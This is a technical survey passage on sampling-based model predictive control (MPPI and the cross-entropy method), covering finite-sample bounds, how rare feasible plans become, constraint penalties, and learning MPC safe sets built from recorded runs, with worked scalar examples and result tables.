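Lowering the temperature removes the bias, but reducing the spread alone does not. With h = σ = 1, a temperature of 1 leaves a third of the original gap, and a temperature of 0.1 leaves about 5%. Reducing the spread to 0.1 at temperature 1 leaves 98%, because the samples are so close together that their costs barely differ. *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) proves the corresponding result for whole plans in linear systems with quadratic costs.

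Repeating the update reduces the gap further. Each pass multiplies it by the same factor, so five passes at a factor of one third leave 0.4% of it. In *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation—Maximization*, Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026) show that MPPI is a case of expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between reweighting possible explanations and refitting a distribution to them. The convergence rate they derive near a solution reduces to the factor above in this example. Their analysis assumes exact averages, which would require infinitely many samples.

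Homburger, Messerer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* that multiplying the spread by β and the temperature by β² gives a plan error of order β² and an excess cost of order β⁴. When β is small, halving it therefore divides the plan error by about 4 and the excess cost by about 16.

This differs from the formula above, where scaling λ and σ² together changes nothing, because the two methods use different weights. Homburger and colleagues leave the cost of the inputs out of the weights and match it to the Gaussian noise, which already makes large inputs rare. Together, the noise and the weights give each plan a density proportional to exp(−J/(β²λ)), which peaks at the best plan.

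If J is symmetric around its minimum, the mean of this density is the best plan and there is no error. Any bias comes from asymmetry. Let d be the distance of a single input from its best value, and suppose that near the minimum the excess cost is

½ad² + (1/6)cd³

The samples then have a variance of about β²λ/a, and the cubic term shifts their mean by about −cβ²λ/(2a²). The cost has zero slope at its minimum, so the excess cost is about a/2 times the square of this shift and scales as β⁴.

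The theorem applies to unconstrained problems with a smooth cost that has a unique global minimum and positive curvature there. Adding input limits alone changes the result. Suppose the best input is full braking and the cost rises at rate g as the brake is released. Every sample then lies on the same side of the optimum, so the average misses it by about β²λ/g. The excess cost is g times this error, or about β²λ, so it shrinks with the square of β rather than its fourth power. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (Didier, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in simulated racing, where MPPI had difficulty sampling the switches between extreme torques that a fast lap requires.

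### Random error and poor coverage

With finitely many samples, the average also varies at random around its infinite-sample value. Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, bound this variation. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

4u_max √(mN/(Mδ)) exp(C²/(2λ²))

Here m is the number of inputs per time step, N the horizon, u_max the largest allowed input and C the highest possible cost of a plan. Quadrupling the sample count halves the bound, but lowering the temperature λ can raise it greatly. For one input with limit 1, a horizon of three steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 261,000 samples if C equals λ and 780 million if C is 3λ.

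The exponential factor is larger than it needs to be. Lei and colleagues' bound is sharper before their last simplification, when it depends on how unevenly the weights are distributed. Since every cost lies between 0 and C, the sharper bound gives a factor of exp(C/(2λ)), which reduces the number of samples from 780 million to 1.9 million. Choosing the temperature still involves a trade-off, because a low temperature reduces the bias but concentrates the weight on a few samples, which makes the average noisier.

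Lei and colleagues observed this conflict in a simulated four-link arm reaching through a narrow passage. Lower temperatures generally brought the infinite-sample plan closer to the best one but increased the random error at 5,000 samples. With the temperature fixed, the random error fell roughly as 1/√M.

A separate problem arises when no samples fall near the best plan. Lei and colleagues' bound on the infinite-sample error shows where this matters. For any distances R > r > 0, the error is at most

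R + [2u_max √(mN) / p(r)] exp(−(γ(R) − Lr)/λ)

provided that γ(R) exceeds Lr. In this formula

- γ(R) is the smallest extra cost of any plan at least R away from the best one,
- L is the Lipschitz constant of the cost as a function of the plan, and
- p(r) is the probability that a random sample falls within r of the best plan.

The last two conditions on a useful bound are a clear cost gap and a reasonable p(r). If p(r) is zero, no temperature makes the bound finite. Uniform sampling over all allowed inputs keeps p(r) positive, but p(r) shrinks very quickly as the horizon grows. With inputs between −1 and 1 and a best plan well inside these limits, about one sample in 1,900 falls within 0.1 of the best plan for three steps, and about one in four trillion for ten steps. Sampling around a good previous plan avoids most of this drop, and in the arm simulation, well-centred samples consistently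 gave smaller random errors.

Walker and colleagues address the random error by replacing random draws with precomputed points that cover the Gaussian evenly. On two standard control tasks, their method gave lower costs and smoother inputs than Pinneri and colleagues' CEM variant, especially with few samples. The choice of centre still matters, because covering the wrong region evenly does not help.

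### Closed-loop guarantees

The controller draws new samples at every step, so a small error at one step does not guarantee that the machine stays near its target. If the probability of a bad draw is 0.001 at each step, at least one bad draw is almost certain over 10,000 independent steps.

For linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian disturbances, Yoon and Kim prove practical exponential stability in expectation, meaning that the expected distance from the target is at most a geometrically shrinking multiple of the starting distance, plus a fixed amount. That amount depends on the disturbances, the bias and random error of MPPI, and the chance of drawing bad samples. The result covers only a finite number of steps, and only runs that stay within a bounded region, which the user can make large enough to include any desired share of runs. The restriction to finite time is unavoidable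 because Gaussian disturbances are unbounded and eventually drive the state out of any bounded region.

Yoon and Kim simulate a system with a position and a speed, in which the input changes the speed. Without disturbances, the system was unstable with 10 or 20 samples and barely stable with 50. They calculate that 153 samples are sufficient, and with 200 the state converged at about the guaranteed rate. But their theorem also requires the bias to be small, and the test does not meet this condition. According to the paper's formulas and printed values, a quantity that must not exceed 0.5 is at least 1.6 at the temperature used. The test therefore illustrates how more samples improve stability but does not confirm the guarantee.

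Lei and colleagues prove semi-global practical recurrence for nonlinear systems. An engineer may choose any bounded set of starting states, any small neighbourhood of the target and any failure probability. With a long enough horizon, a low enough temperature and then enough samples, the state enters that neighbourhood at least once within some finite time, except with the chosen probability. Recurrence is weaker than stability because it does not require the state to stay there.

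The proof assumes that every state has a unique best plan, which again fails for a car that could pass an obstacle equally well on either side.

| Result | Samples | Main assumptions | Conclusion | State constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homburger and colleagues | Infinite | Smooth cost, unique minimum, no input limits | Plan error of order β², excess cost of order β⁴ | None |
| Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab | Infinite | Smooth sampling distribution; the cost may have jumps | Repeated updates improve the sampling distribution | Only as penalties |
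| Yoon and Kim | Finite | Linear system, quadratic cost, small bias | Practical exponential stability in expectation | None |
| Lei and colleagues | Finite | Bounded inputs, unique best plan | Semi-global practical recurrence | Only as penalties |

None of these results establishes recursive feasibility. An obstacle can enter the cost as a penalty, but a bound on total cost does not by itself rule out a collision.

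### How rare feasible plans can be

Random search can easily miss every feasible plan, as the scalar example shows. The system is x⁺ = 1.2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, and the terminal set is the largest safe set, |x| ≤ 5. Suppose the state is 4.9 and the computer draws each input uniformly between −1 and 1.

For a one-step plan, the next state is 5.88 + u, so u must be at most −0.88. Inputs from −1 to −0.88 make up 6% of the range.

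For a three-step plan, let v₀, v₁ and v₂ be the amounts by which the inputs fall short of full braking, so that u = −1 + v at each step. Full braking throughout ends at 4.8272, which leaves a margin of 0.1728. The plan is feasible if

1.44v₀ + 1.2v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0.1728

The allowed plans form a cube with sides of length 2 and volume 8. The feasible ones fill a small pyramid in one corner, with volume

0.1728³ / (6 × 1.44 × 1.2) ≈ 0.0005

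The feasible share is therefore about 0.000062, or 1 in 16,000. The chance that 1,000 independent samples contain no feasible plan is (1 − 0.000062)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 94%.

| Horizon | Feasible share | Chance that 1,000 samples contain no feasible plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 6% | Practically zero |
| 2 steps | 1 in 460 | 12% |
| 3 steps | 1 in 16,000 | 94% |
| 5 steps | 1 in 25 million | Over 99.99% |

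A longer horizon lets an exact optimiser find feasible plans from more states if the terminal set is small, but it also makes random search harder. Random search is hardest near the edge of the safe set. From x = 3, about 44% of three-step plans are feasible, so a test that starts in the middle of the safe set would not reveal this difficulty.

### Limits as finite penalties

Sampling methods usually convert a hard limit into a large penalty. Williams and colleagues added 100,000 for each time step in which a simulated quadrotor was in a crash. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control for Agile Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Minařík, Pěnička and colleagues, 2024) used a factor of a million for collisions. Such penalties often work well. In the 2024 paper's tests, the drones avoided all obstacles, including dead ends from which they had to retreat.

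A penalty can only change the relative weights of the plans in the sample. Suppose that every three-step plan from x = 4.9 has the same ordinary cost and that infeasible plans cost an extra P. If none of the 1,000 samples is feasible, the factor exp(−P/λ) appears in every term of the weight formula and cancels, so the penalty has no effect, however large it is. The averaged plan is also infeasible, because all the samples end above 5 and, in a linear system, their average ends at the average of those end states.

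Even with infinitely many samples, which would include feasible plans, the penalty P would have to be large enough to offset the rarity of those plans. There are about 16,000 infeasible plans for each feasible one, so the feasible plans carry most of the weight only if P exceeds about 9.7λ. At P = 5λ, infeasible plans carry 99% of the weight. Raising P far enough solves this but leaves the average dependent on the few feasible samples. *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) describes the same effect when a controller discards infeasible samples altogether, because the effective sample size falls and a few plans dominate the average.

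Large penalties also make the finite-sample bounds useless, because C must include the penalty. With C = 100,000 and λ = 1, even the smaller exponential factor in the bound is exp(50,000).

A penalty that grows with the size of the violation lets the search rank infeasible plans. In the same example, suppose CEM draws 1,000 plans uniformly at random and ranks them by how far they end beyond 5. The best ten will probably all be infeasible, but they brake hard. If CEM fits an independent Gaussian to each input across these ten plans and sets any newly sampled input below −1 to −1, roughly 2% of the plans in the second round are feasible. A second round of 1,000 plans should therefore contain about 20 feasible ones.

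Graded penalties do not always remove the problem. An obstacle can create a dead end in which every small change to the plan increases the violation, even though a very different route is clear. With a finite penalty, the optimiser can also choose a plan that violates a constraint if every feasible plan in the sample has a higher total cost, penalties included. Raising the penalty prevents this, but not violations that occur because the sample contains no feasible plan.

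### Averages that break the limits

If all the samples are feasible, their average is also feasible for a linear system with convex constraints. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Lei and colleagues assume a convex input set for the same reason, so that when MPPI averages allowed inputs, the result is also allowed. Obstacles make the allowed set of positions non-convex.

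Suppose a car drives towards an obstacle that extends 1 metre to each side of the centre line. Half of the plans pass 1.5 metres to the left of the line and half pass the same distance to the right. With equal weights, the averaged plan goes through the middle of the obstacle. If the left-hand plans hold a share w of the weight, the average passes 1.5(2w − 1) metres to the left, so it clears the obstacle only if one side holds more than five-sixths of the weight. If all plans on the same side have the same cost, the two sides' costs must differ by more than λ ln 5, or about 1.6λ. Lowering the temperature λ reduces the required difference but increases random error.

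Williams and colleagues recognised that averaging might fail when several distinct routes are good, but they saw no sign of this in their experiments, even in a field of obstacles. One reason may be that random variation soon shifts the average towards one side, and the controller then samples around that side. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab, however, found the problem in a simulated car. When the car was near an obstacle, averaging kept it heading straight for the obstacle, and many of the new samples were infeasible.

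A mixture of two Gaussians replaced the single one, so that one component could follow the left-hand route and the other the right-hand route. With one update per time step, the mixture reduced the share of rejected samples from 56% to 51%. With five updates, both versions rejected about 46%. The mixture helped more when an obstacle grew during planning and the route both versions had initially selected became the one with the higher cost. The mixture still contained plans for the other side and switched to them, while the single Gaussian stayed with its original route.

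The planner draws samples until at least 1,024 are feasible, which ensures it has feasible plans to average. The number of draws this takes is unpredictable. In the scalar example at x = 4.9, a three-step planner would need about 16 million draws per update.

Didier and colleagues instead put the constraints into the averaging step. They show that the MPPI average is the plan U that minimises

w₁‖U − U₁‖² + … + w_M‖U − U_M‖²

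This is an ordinary weighted least-squares problem without constraints. Adding the model, the limits and a terminal set as constraints makes the solution the feasible plan that best fits the samples. If the usual average is feasible, it is also the solution to the constrained problem.

Obstacles make the constrained problem non-convex, so its solver can still fail. Didier and colleagues run a few rounds of sequential quadratic programming, starting from the MPPI plan, and sample around the result at the next time step. They also steer the samples with a safe set they calculated in advance for a simple car model. The table compares collision rates for this combination, the solver alone, and an MPPI variant that corrects sampled inputs whenever the next state would leave the safe set.

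| Simulation | Solver alone | MPPI with corrected samples | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered field, 100 runs | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Racing, simple car model | 68% | 4% | 0% |
| Racing, model with tyre slip | 58% | Not reported | 0% |

In the cluttered field, the constrained average without the other two links between MPPI and the solver still collided in 55% of runs. Correct constraints were therefore not enough to prevent collisions when the solver started from a poor guess. The combination took about 20 milliseconds per step in a real-time simulation, compared with about 9 for MPPI and 1 for the solver alone. The combination had no strict guarantee in these tests, because the solver treated the constraints as soft and the controller reused its previous solution whenever the solver found no feasible plan.

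### Keeping the old plan as a candidate

Using the shifted plan from the proof of recursive feasibility fixes this with much less computation. Suppose the state was 4.75 and the previous plan was −0.8, −0.98, −0.98. The first input takes the state to 4.9, and the other two hold it there. The terminal controller u = −0.2x gives −0.98 at 4.9, so the shifted plan is −0.98, −0.98, −0.98. This plan is feasible, so adding it to the 1,000 random plans eliminates the 94% risk of having no feasible candidate.

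The shifted plan is also a good centre for sampling. If the computer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each input and raises any value below −1 to −1, nearly four in five of the resulting plans are feasible, compared with 1 in 16,000 under uniform sampling.

Common versions of MPPI and CEM already shift the old plan, but this does not guarantee feasibility. Williams and colleagues centre their samples on the shifted plan and add noise to every sample, so the shifted plan itself is not a candidate. Pinneri and colleagues carry over some of the elite plans but complete each one with a random input. If the state has reached 4.9 under such a plan, a uniformly random last input keeps it within 5 only 6% of the time. Walker and colleagues mention zero as a common choice for the last input, which would take the state from 4.9 to 5.88. The proof requires the last input to come from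 the terminal controller.

Including the shifted plan in an MPPI average is not enough either, since the average can still be infeasible. A safe version works as follows:

1. Shift the old plan, append the terminal controller's input, and keep this plan unchanged.
2. Sample around it and compute a new plan with CEM or MPPI.
3. Simulate the new plan and check every constraint, including the terminal set.
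4. Use the new plan if it is feasible and costs no more than the shifted plan. Otherwise use the shifted plan.

The number of samples then affects performance but not recursive feasibility, provided that the model and the terminal set are exact. The cost test in step 4 is the previous section's main condition for stability.

Other structured candidates can widen the search. *MP-MPPI* (2026) adds a few standard manoeuvres to the random samples. In 100 simulated runs through a field of obstacles, the extended controller travelled further and never collided, while ordinary MPPI collided once. One collision is too small a difference to show that the method is safer. Unlike the shifted plan, a standard manoeuvre is not guaranteed to be feasible from the current state.

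A feasible shifted plan may not exist in several situations, such as at start-up, when there is no previous plan to shift. In the scalar example with a three-step horizon, uniform sampling needs about 74,000 samples to find a feasible plan with 99% probability. An engineer can avoid this search by starting the machine in a state with an obvious safe plan, such as standing still, or by running a slower solver before the machine moves.

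A disturbance can also make the old plan infeasible. If the state arrives at 4.96 instead of 4.9, the shifted plan ends at 5.004, just outside the terminal set. Full braking would still work, but the sampler has to find a new plan close to it. If the state arrives at 5.01, no feasible plan exists, so more samples cannot help. Constraint tightening prevents both cases when the disturbance has a known bound. An obstacle that moves unexpectedly can also block the stored route.

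Many systems have no known terminal set or terminal controller. The computer can still shift the old plan, but it has no input to add at the end that is guaranteed to keep the plan safe.

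## Safe sets built from recorded trajectories

A machine's past runs can supply both a safe terminal set and a terminal controller. If a car passed through a state and went on to finish its lap without leaving the track, that state was safe, and the inputs that followed can serve as the terminal controller. This approach suits machines that repeat one task, because each successful attempt adds states to the set. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) applies it to racing drones, building the terminal set and the terminal cost from earlier successful flights.

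### Learning MPC

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, call this method learning MPC. Every run starts from the same state and heads for the same target, where the machine can rest. The first run comes from any controller that works, however slowly. For a race car, they suggest following a path at very low speed. The computer then

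1. stores every state of each successful run, with the input applied there,
2. adds up, for each stored state, the cost that the rest of the run incurred (the cost-to-go), and
3. controls the next run by MPC, with the stored states as the terminal set and their costs-to-go as the terminal cost.

If several runs passed through the same state, the lowest of their costs-to-go counts.

In a deterministic system with an exact model, the stored states form a safe set because the input stored with each state leads to the next state of the same run, which is also in the set. Replaying the stored inputs can therefore serve as the terminal controller κ in the proof of recursive feasibility. The condition on the terminal cost holds too, because the cost-to-go of a stored state is the stage cost there plus the cost-to-go of the next state. At the start of a new run, the first N inputs of the previous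 run are a feasible plan, and at each later step the shifted plan is feasible.

The cost of a run also never rises from one run to the next:

cost of the previous run ≥ cost of the best first plan ≥ cost of the new run

The first inequality holds because the opening steps of the previous run, with the cost-to-go from the state where they end, form a feasible plan for the optimiser. The second holds because, by the cost-decrease argument, the total cost of a run is at most the cost of its first plan.

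Rosolia and Borrelli assume that the computer solves each planning problem exactly, but these two results need less. The computer can use the first steps of the previous run as its initial plan, then follow the rule of Scokaert and colleagues and accept only feasible plans whose cost is no higher than that of the shifted previous plan. A further result does depend on exact solutions. If successive runs converge to one trajectory, then for strictly convex problems and under some technical conditions, no path between any two of its states has a lower cost.

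In a simulated system with a position and a speed, the cost fell from 57.20 on the first run to 49.93 on the second and 49.916 by the tenth, which matched the exact optimum. A simulated car that had to drive around an obstacle needed 39 steps at first, then 21, 18, 17 and 16.

This method adds computation because the terminal set is a list of separate points. In the car example, the computer solves one planning problem for every stored state that could still be the best end point. Random sampling cannot meet this terminal constraint, because a random plan has zero probability of ending exactly on a given point.

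### Filling the gaps between stored states

One way to get a solid set from separate recorded states is to take their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017) shows that this hull is control invariant if the system is linear and the constraints are convex. Suppose the stored inputs take states a and b to a⁺ and b⁺. At the midpoint of a and b, the average of those two inputs leads to the midpoint of a⁺ and b⁺, which is also in the hull. The same holds for any other weighted average.

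In a nonlinear system the average input may lead somewhere else, and Rosolia and Borrelli warn that the guarantees are then generally lost. Take the system

x⁺ = 2 − x², with |x| ≤ 1.5

which has no input and rests at 1. A run that starts at −1 goes to 1 and stays there, so it succeeds, and the stored states −1 and 1 form a safe set. Their hull runs from −1 to 1 and includes 0. From 0, the next state is 2, which breaks the limit.

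Suppose a racing car travels at 40 metres per second on two straights, 100 and 300 metres into the lap, and slows to 10 metres per second for a bend at 200 metres. The midpoint of the two fast states is a speed of 40 metres per second at 200 metres, which is in the bend. The convex hull of the recorded states contains this midpoint, even though no successful run took the bend at that speed.

Racing controllers reduce this problem by using only stored states close to the planned position. *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing* (2023) takes the hull of the nearest states from recent laps, and acknowledges that this gives up guaranteed feasibility for faster computation. *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026) uses 16 neighbouring states from each of the two latest accepted laps, and keeps the end of the plan near their hull with a soft constraint.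 Neighbouring states come from the same part of the track, so their hull no longer averages across a bend, though smaller errors of the same kind remain.

### Runs with disturbances

Rosolia and Borrelli say that "all the guarantees are lost" when their deterministic method is used on a system with disturbances. A stored input no longer leads to the stored next state, and a recorded run may have succeeded only by luck.

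In the scalar example, a lucky run can put an unsafe state in the set. With an added disturbance w, uniformly random between −0.1 and 0.1, the largest robust safe set is |x| ≤ 4.5. If runs start at 5 and brake at full strength, the disturbances alone determine which way the state drifts. By symmetry, half of the runs drift down to 4.5 and are safe from there, and the other half end up beyond 10. The computer stores only successful runs, so after the first success it lists 5 as safe, although half of all attempts from there fail even with the best possible braking.

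Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*, define the safe set as every state that the controller could reach under any sequence of disturbances, not just the states visited in recorded runs. If the controller keeps the system within its limits and brings it to the target region under all disturbances, this set is robust control invariant. For a linear system, the set's convex hull is also robust control invariant.

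Finding all reachable states takes a lot of computation, so in practice they simulate a number of runs, called rollouts, and take the hull of the states visited. They state that this smaller set "is not invariant", because a new disturbance sequence can carry the system outside it. They measured how often this happened in 1,000 further simulations of a system with a position and a speed. The second row gives the share of steps on which the estimated cost-to-go did not fall as the stability proof requires.

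| | 100 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| States that left the sampled safe set | About 3.6% | About 0.3% |
| Failures of the cost-to-go to decrease | About 10.1% | About 4.3% |

A simple count gives a similar size for the first row. If the state is a single number, a new run's value at a given time step is equally likely to take any rank among the R + 1 values from that run and R rollouts. It therefore lies outside the range of the rollouts with probability 2/(R + 1), which is one in three for five rollouts, 2% for 100, and 0.2% for 1,000.

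Leaving the sampled set is not yet a violation, since the next plan may lead back into it, but the proof no longer guarantees that such a plan exists. Even a small exit rate per step makes leaving the set likelier over a long run. At 0.3% per step, a 100-step run would have a 26% chance of leaving the set at least once if the steps were independent.

Some methods keep the guarantee for linear systems. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) builds the set from the states that any disturbance could produce over the planning horizon. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) stores predicted tubes, which contain every state the system could reach at each future step, instead of measured trajectories. Both methods yield robust control invariant sets, but they don't cover the nonlinear robots for which engineers most want to use recorded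 runs.

### Counting nearby states as safe

*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) applies learning MPC to nonlinear robots whose dynamics are unknown. Neural networks learn the dynamics and the cost-to-go, first from demonstrations and then from the robot's own attempts, and the cross-entropy method (CEM) searches for plans. Because sampled plans never end exactly on a stored state, SAVED counts any state within a distance α of a stored one as safe. It simulates each candidate plan several times with the learned model and discards the plan if any simulation ends outside the safe set, or if more than a chosen share of simulations violate a limit.

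SAVED never violated a constraint in four simulated navigation tasks. On a da Vinci surgical robot tying knots, it succeeded in more than 75% of the first 50 training attempts, with occasional constraint violations. It then tied all 20 knots in a final test. The average knot took 21.9 time steps, compared with 34 in the demonstrations.

In one comparison, the same robot had to trace a figure of eight while staying within a centimetre of a reference path. A planner with no terminal set or learned cost-to-go had to look 30 steps ahead instead of 10, and it violated the constraint on nearly every attempt. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that CEM was unlikely to sample any feasible plan of that length. A terminal set, even an approximate one, therefore also helps a sampling planner by allowing a shorter horizon.

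The method is sensitive to α. In a simulated task with an obstacle, the robot could barely explore when α was small and entered unsafe regions early in training when α was large. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave safety guarantees to future work.

In the scalar example without disturbances, a computer that has stored the safe state 5 and uses α = 0.1 counts 5.1 as safe, which is the same error as the oversized terminal set |x| ≤ 5.1. The damage stays hidden for a long time:

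| Steps after reaching 5.1 | State under full braking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.10 |
| 5 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 5.62 |
| 15 | 6.54 |
| 20 | 8.83 |
| 21 | 9.60 |
| 22 | 10.52 |

A planner with a horizon of 10 steps first predicts the violation at step 12, when the state is 5.89, well past the last point at which the violation could be avoided. Halving α to 0.05 only delays the violation from step 22 to step 26.

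From 5.1, no plan of any length can end in the enlarged set again. If the terminal set is a hard constraint, the planner immediately reports that it has no feasible plan, which is the one early warning. If the set is enforced by a finite penalty instead, every candidate plan incurs the same penalty and the controller keeps running.

### ABC-LMPC in theory and in code

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *ABC-LMPC*, add theorems to a similar program. The initials stand for "adjustable boundary condition", because the start and the goal may change between runs. The system is nonlinear, with a known model and random disturbances of bounded size. The theorems assume that

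- the stage cost is zero in the goal set and at least some fixed positive amount elsewhere,
- the goal set is robust control invariant, and
- the first controller, if there is one, respects the limits under every disturbance and reaches the goal at finite expected cost.

As in the 2019 linear paper, the safe set contains all states that the earlier controllers could reach under any disturbance. The planner searches over policies, rules that choose each input after the state at that step is known. It accepts a sequence of policies only if the end state lies in the safe set for every disturbance. The terminal cost is the lowest expected cost-to-go of any earlier controller, and infinite outside the safe set.

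Under these assumptions, Thananjeyan and colleagues prove recursive feasibility (Lemma 1) and show that the probability of being outside the goal shrinks to zero (Lemma 2). They also prove that the expected cost from a fixed start never rises from one iteration to the next (Theorem 1) and that the set of states from which the controller can start never shrinks (Lemma 3).

They describe the exact planning problem as generally intractable, and their program replaces four parts of it:

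| In the theorems | In the program | Results this removes |
|---|---|---|
| All reachable states | States visited in five rollouts per iteration | Lemma 1 |
| Membership in the safe set | A distance of at most α from a stored state | Lemma 1 |
| The best sequence of policies | CEM over fixed lists of inputs, with finite penalties | Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 |
| Exact expected cost-to-go | An ensemble of five neural networks | Theorem 1, and Lemma 2 if the errors are large |

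The proofs of Lemma 2 and Theorem 1 both use Lemma 1, so each of the first three replacements removes all three results.

**Reachable states.** By the count above, one new value in three falls outside the range recorded in five rollouts, even for a single number at a single time step. States from other time steps and earlier iterations fill some of the gaps. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that their sampled set is not robust control invariant and say that it becomes more accurate with enough rollouts. Lemma 3 still holds formally, because the collection of stored states still only grows. But a starting state is no longer guaranteed to be safe just because some policy could reach that collection from it.

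More rollouts would not fix the second replacement, which concerns membership in the safe set. In the navigation task, α is 2 and the state includes position and velocity. The robot can therefore count as safe at the same position as a stored state while moving 2 units faster, even though its maximum force is 1. Near an obstacle, it may be unable to lose that extra speed in time.

**Policies.** A fixed list of inputs cannot react to disturbances. In the scalar example with |w| ≤ 0.1, the disturbances can shift the end of an N-step plan in either direction by up to

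0.1 × (1 + 1.2 + … + 1.2ᴺ⁻¹) = 0.5 × (1.2ᴺ − 1)

Over 15 steps, the basic horizon in these experiments, the shift is 7.2, but the robust safe set extends only 4.5 to either side of zero. So from any starting state, no fixed list of 15 inputs can guarantee that the state ends in the safe set. A policy that corrects the previous deviation at each step keeps the shift within 0.1. The proof of Lemma 1 depends on being able to correct deviations, because it completes the next plan with an earlier controller that reacts to the state.

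The penalties weaken Lemma 1 in another way. The program adds a million to the cost of a plan that ends outside the safe set and a hundred million for each state that violates a limit. The lemma's proof shows that the expected cost of the plan is finite, which implies feasibility only because infeasible plans have infinite cost. With finite penalties, infeasible plans also have finite cost, so the proof no longer shows that the plan is feasible.

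Errors in the neural networks that approximate the cost-to-go do the least harm. Like other errors in the terminal cost, they do not affect recursive feasibility, and an error of at most ε reduces the guaranteed decrease in cost per step by 2ε. The stage cost is 1 for every step outside the goal, so convergence is still guaranteed if the errors are less than half a time step and everything else is exact. Theorem 1 no longer holds, because even a small error can give a worse plan a lower estimated cost.

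### Three simulated tasks

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the program on a point mass that had to steer around an obstacle, a seven-joint arm that had to reach past an obstacle, and a pendulum that had to swing up and balance. Each cost is the average number of time steps spent outside the goal.

| Task | Cost of the demonstrations | Cost after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass, starting 50 units from the goal | 42.58 | About 20 |
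| Seven-joint arm | 37.77 | About 18 |
| Pendulum | No demonstrations | 0 in the last iteration reported |

The point mass reached roughly this level after one iteration. In a separate test, the program moved the start of the point mass from 25 to 70 units away over 20 iterations. The cost from the farthest start was 29.4, compared with 21 for SAVED, which was given 100 demonstrations from that start.

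The program violated no constraint during learning in any of these tests. However, each iteration's controller made only five runs, and a controller with a 20% chance of violating a constraint on each run would complete five runs without a violation about a third of the time.

For the pendulum, the goal set contains every orientation within 45° of upright, at any speed. A pendulum swinging through the top fast enough is in this set but cannot stay in it, so the set does not meet the second assumption. The reported costs are consistent with this. In iteration 12, the pendulum started inside the goal set, 32° from upright, but spent 36 of its 40 time steps outside. In iteration 15, it started 15° from upright and spent 13.8 steps outside. The cost of zero came in iteration 18, when the pendulum started less than 1° from upright.

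### Selection of falsely safe plans

A planner that compares many candidates is more exposed to errors in the safe set than their average rate suggests. Suppose the safety check wrongly passes 1% of candidate plans, and the planner draws 100 independent candidates. The probability that the check wrongly passes at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 400 candidates, the number that ABC-LMPC draws in each round of CEM for the point mass and the arm, it is 98%.

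Whether the planner picks such a plan depends on the plan's cost. If the errors are independent of cost, the lowest-cost candidate is falsely safe only 1% of the time, however many candidates there are. If falsely safe plans always have lower cost than the others, the planner picks one 63% of the time. Many control tasks are closer to the second case. For example, a car must brake to be able to take the next bend, and a plan that wrongly passes the check without braking takes less time. Reducing the 63% to 1% would require a check that is wrong for only one candidate in 10,000.

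The candidates are not really independent, since similar plans tend to end near the same misjudged state. As a result, errors are rarer but clustered. CEM adds to the problem by concentrating its next round around the best-scoring plans.

Selection also distorts the terminal cost. The original learning MPC gives each state the lowest cost-to-go measured from it, which with disturbances is the cost of the luckiest run. If five runs from the same state have normally distributed costs with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest is on average 2.3 below the true mean. In their 2019 paper, Rosolia and Borrelli avoid this by fitting a plane that lies above all the costs measured at each time step.

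Even without disturbances, the optimiser favours the stored states with the lowest cost. In an obstacle example in *MM-LMPC* (2026), standard learning MPC kept refining a longer route because the first run along it had a relatively low cost, and it hardly improved the other routes. The result was slower but still safe. If the safe set contains errors, however, the same preference for low cost leads the planner towards them.

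### SIT-LMPC

In *SIT-LMPC*, Zang, Amine and colleagues (2026) blame this kind of selection for crashes of ABC-LMPC. Their method, safe information-theoretic learning MPC, replaces CEM with MPPI, which takes a weighted average of its samples and so depends less on any single one. It also makes two other changes.

The first is an adaptive penalty. A high fixed penalty makes the controller slow and a low one makes it unsafe, so the computer tries many values at every time step:

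1. Sample input sequences and simulate them once.
2. Draw many random pairs of penalty weights, one weight for the distance by which states exceed the limits and one for the distance of the end state from the terminal set.
3. For each pair, compute the MPPI average from the same simulations.
4. Check which of the averaged plans are feasible, and use the cheapest of these.
5. If none is feasible, use the plan with the smallest total violation.

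Step 4 checks the averaged plan, which plain MPPI does not do. It still picks the passing plan with the lowest objective value, but from a set of averages instead of individual samples. In step 5, the controller sometimes follows a plan already found to be infeasible, which may be the best available choice but does not provide recursive feasibility.

The second change is to estimate the cost-to-go with normalising flows, neural networks that turn a simple random variable into a complicated distribution through a series of invertible steps. They can represent the distribution of costs from a state where most runs finish quickly and a few take much longer. The planner uses only the mean of this distribution, so the extra detail helps only by making the mean more accurate.

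Zang and colleagues define the terminal set as the convex hull of all states from successful runs. Their racing car is nonlinear and subject to noise, so neither the linear argument nor the deterministic one applies, and the hull need not be invariant. It can include states in which the car takes a bend at full speed. They support their safety claim with experiments, running each controller five times per experiment.

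In the simplest experiment, a simulated point mass without noise travelled 60 units around an obstacle. The original learning MPC, ABC-LMPC and SIT-LMPC all became faster from run to run without colliding, and SIT-LMPC improved fastest. The original learning MPC settled on a slower route, as one would expect from its gradient-based solver.

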